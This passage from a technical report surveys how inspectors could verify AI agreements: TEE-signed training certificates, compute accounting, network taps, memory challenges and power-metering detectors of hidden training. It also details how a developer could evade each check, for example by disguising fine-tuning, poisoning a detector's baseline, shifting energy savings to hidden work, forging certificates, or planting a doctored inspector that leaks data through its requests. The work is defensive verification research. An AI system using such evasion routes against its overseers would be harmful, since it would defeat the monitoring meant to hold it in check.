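A TEE could avoid the repeated training by certifying the original run. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes such a system, built at Nokia Bell Labs. A controller program in an Intel SGX enclave sets up a confidential virtual machine, which runs publicly available code on a confidential dataset, model or piece of software. The controller then signs a certificate containing the hashes of the code, the inputs and the outputs. The controller's attestation report contains the matching public key, so anyone can check the certificate after the virtual machine has shut down.

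The certificate can also record facts that nobody could recover later. Akkus and Rimac call these ephemeral properties, which exist only during the computation, unlike persistent properties such as a dataset's statistics, which anyone with the dataset can recalculate. Their two examples are where the computation ran and how much energy it used, though they measure both only with proof-of-concept methods.

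In the running example, a certificate could state which code and data produced a model. The inspector would compare the data with the prohibited dataset without repeating weeks of training. However, if one of the inputs was a model that the developer had already trained on the prohibited dataset, the certificate would be accurate but the verdict would be wrong. The parties would need certificates for every earlier stage, back to the random starting weights.

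CACTEE also assumes that the TEE is intact and that the asset's owner does not collude with the service provider. In an inspection, the developer might be both the owner and the provider. If the developer used a memory interposer during training, it could forge the certificate months before the inspection, and running the inspector in a jointly guarded building would not reveal the forgery.

### Why an attestation cannot rule out a second workload

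A TEE attests only to itself, so every declared workload could pass its check while a second virtual machine ran something else. In Gloria Z's example, an operator with 10,000 GPUs could reach the 10²⁴ operations of MIRI's proposed treaty threshold by hiding 1% of them. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, those 100 GPUs would take 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, which she rounds to about 100.

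Compute accounting addresses this problem by limiting how much work could go unrecorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips do, lets others verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. In Gloria Z's example, 10²⁴ operations take about 278,000 GPU-hours. The data centre provides 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, so verified records of a little over 96% of them would rule out a violation within that month. Over a year, the records would have to cover about 99.7%, because hidden work can add up from month to month.

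The developer could also overstate its declared work, for example by reporting 100 GPUs for a job that used 99. Rerunning a random sample of jobs would help expose this. Gloria Z still lists completeness among the problems with "no settled design".

### Evidence from outside the machine

Inspectors can use ordinary methods to count the chips in a declared building. Finding buildings that the developer or its government has not declared is harder. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing declarations with information about the electricity grid, since a large data centre is hard to power unnoticed. They also warn that secret chip production would make any count misleading.

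Wiring can limit what the counted chips can do. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a finished model's answers but not the updates that chips exchange while training together. This wiring would suit a data centre that only runs finished models, but not one that trains them.

**Network taps.** A tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. In Cankaya's design, taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers and send out only the hashes, while the developer keeps the traffic or the means to reproduce it. A hidden workload could still run, but its results would have to leave either through a tap, where they would appear as data that no declared work explains, or by another route, such as radio or the power line.

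Tapping is a mature technology in other fields. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp its network traffic. For AI inspections, Cankaya lists several unsolved problems, including how much of a data centre's outgoing traffic anyone could explain by repeating the computation. Training is harder to monitor than running a finished model because the chips exchange far more data. The taps would have to handle the very fast links between chips, or the monitored boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster.

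**Memory challenges.** The inspecting party can ask a server, without warning, for a randomly chosen piece of the data its memory should hold. A server reads its own memory in roughly 0.1 microseconds, while fetching from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, so a late answer suggests that the data was elsewhere. The inspecting party can also fill the whole memory with random data and challenge it in the same way, which leaves no room for a hidden model. The process interrupts normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it includes the storage drives. The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments with this method. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

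Researchers have tested **power metering** more thoroughly than the other methods. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current drawn by an H200 GPU and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on model types its classifier had not seen. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached 98% with the GPU's own sensor readings, which an operator might falsify. Both classifiers did worse against some disguises they had not trained on. The second classifier's detection rate fell to 43% for one disguised form of low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that uses few computing resources.

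Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach by recording what the declared work looks like and flagging everything else. The test used one H200 running a small model, and the declared work was answering requests and standing idle. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the requests, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

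The recording of normal work is the weak point. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of failure. Both parties would therefore have to guard the GPU during the recording. The test did not include an operator who tailored the disguise to evade the detector.

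All three studies tried to distinguish training from other work. In the running example, a developer that trains models openly could still hide prohibited training among permitted training, because the current is unlikely to show which dataset the GPU is learning from.

A meter is also poor at measuring how much work a chip has done, because the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the values and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing this allows. Leaving aside overheads such as cooling, the limit set by energy is

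hidden work = declared work × (highest cost − lowest cost) / lowest cost of hidden work

where each cost is the energy per operation. The operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the energy it saves on hidden work, so the total looks normal. The table applies their results, measured on A100 GPUs, to Gloria Z's data centre.

| What the inspecting party has | Hidden work, as a share of declared capacity | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
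|---|---|---|
| Power meter alone, theoretical worst case | 116% | 1 day |
| Power meter alone, schedule designed to cheat | at least 41% | under 3 days |
| Power meter, repeated computations and the tightest restrictions | 5.9% | 20 days |

The share can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. Even the best result leaves a share almost six times the 1% in Gloria Z's example. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work really ran, which the parties would have to check separately.

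Metering a whole building would need fewer sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector for this and estimates what it would cost an operator to defeat it, but the power readings came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre.

Detailed power readings can expose secrets, and Kimpson's probe took almost 200,000 readings a second. The readings should therefore go encrypted to the inspector, not directly to the inspecting party.

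### Submitting records or letting the inspector fetch them

In the check described above, the developer submits the records. The inspector could instead connect to the developer's file servers and job scheduler and fetch the records itself. It might then find a run in the scheduler's list that the developer would have left out. But the developer's own software would answer each request and could return a doctored list. Direct access is much more valuable when the developer does not control the source, as with a tap or a power meter that both parties installed.

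Fetching also creates security risks. Each request is an output that bypasses the gate on the verdict. A request that picks one of a million files can carry about 20 bits, compared with 1.58 for the verdict, and 100 such requests could carry 2,000. A developer that watched the requests could learn about the secret tests, and a doctored inspector could use its requests to signal what it had read to an accomplice on the network. An open connection also gives the developer repeated chances to attack the inspector with malformed replies. If someone took over an inspector with permission to read the whole facility, they could reach secrets unrelated to the inspection.

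Cankaya's procedure avoids most of these risks, because the random selection arrives over a one-way link and the developer submits the records. The developer cannot choose what to send, since the records must match the earlier hashes. Sensors could also deliver their readings over one-way links. The parties should fix the selection before the inspector opens any records, so that their contents cannot influence the requests.

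### Which rules need completeness

A true record is enough to show that a required action happened, but showing that a forbidden action never happened takes a complete account of every place where it could have. The wording of the prohibition therefore determines how large that account must be.

| Rule | What has to be complete |
|---|---|
| The developer ran an agreed safety test on this model | Nothing, as one true record is enough |
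| The developer did not train this model on the prohibited dataset | The history of this model, from its starting weights |
| The developer trained none of its publicly available models on that dataset | The list of those models and the history of each |
| The developer carried out no training run above 10²⁴ operations | The use of its chips, except for an amount too small to reach the threshold |
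| The developer trained no model at all on that dataset | The use of every chip it can reach, with almost no exceptions |

The last two rules differ greatly in difficulty. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning a model of 10 billion parameters on 100 million tokens from the prohibited dataset would therefore take

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

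The hidden 1% of Gloria Z's data centre would need 116 days to break the rule on large training runs, but could do this fine-tuning in a minute.

A rule about a named model is much easier to check, because an unrecorded training stage would break the chain of hashes from the model's starting weights to its final ones. But the developer could still evade the rule by secretly training another model on the prohibited dataset and using its answers as training data for the named one. The agreement should therefore also require the developer to account for the origin of any machine-written training data and provide the same kind of history for each model that produced it.
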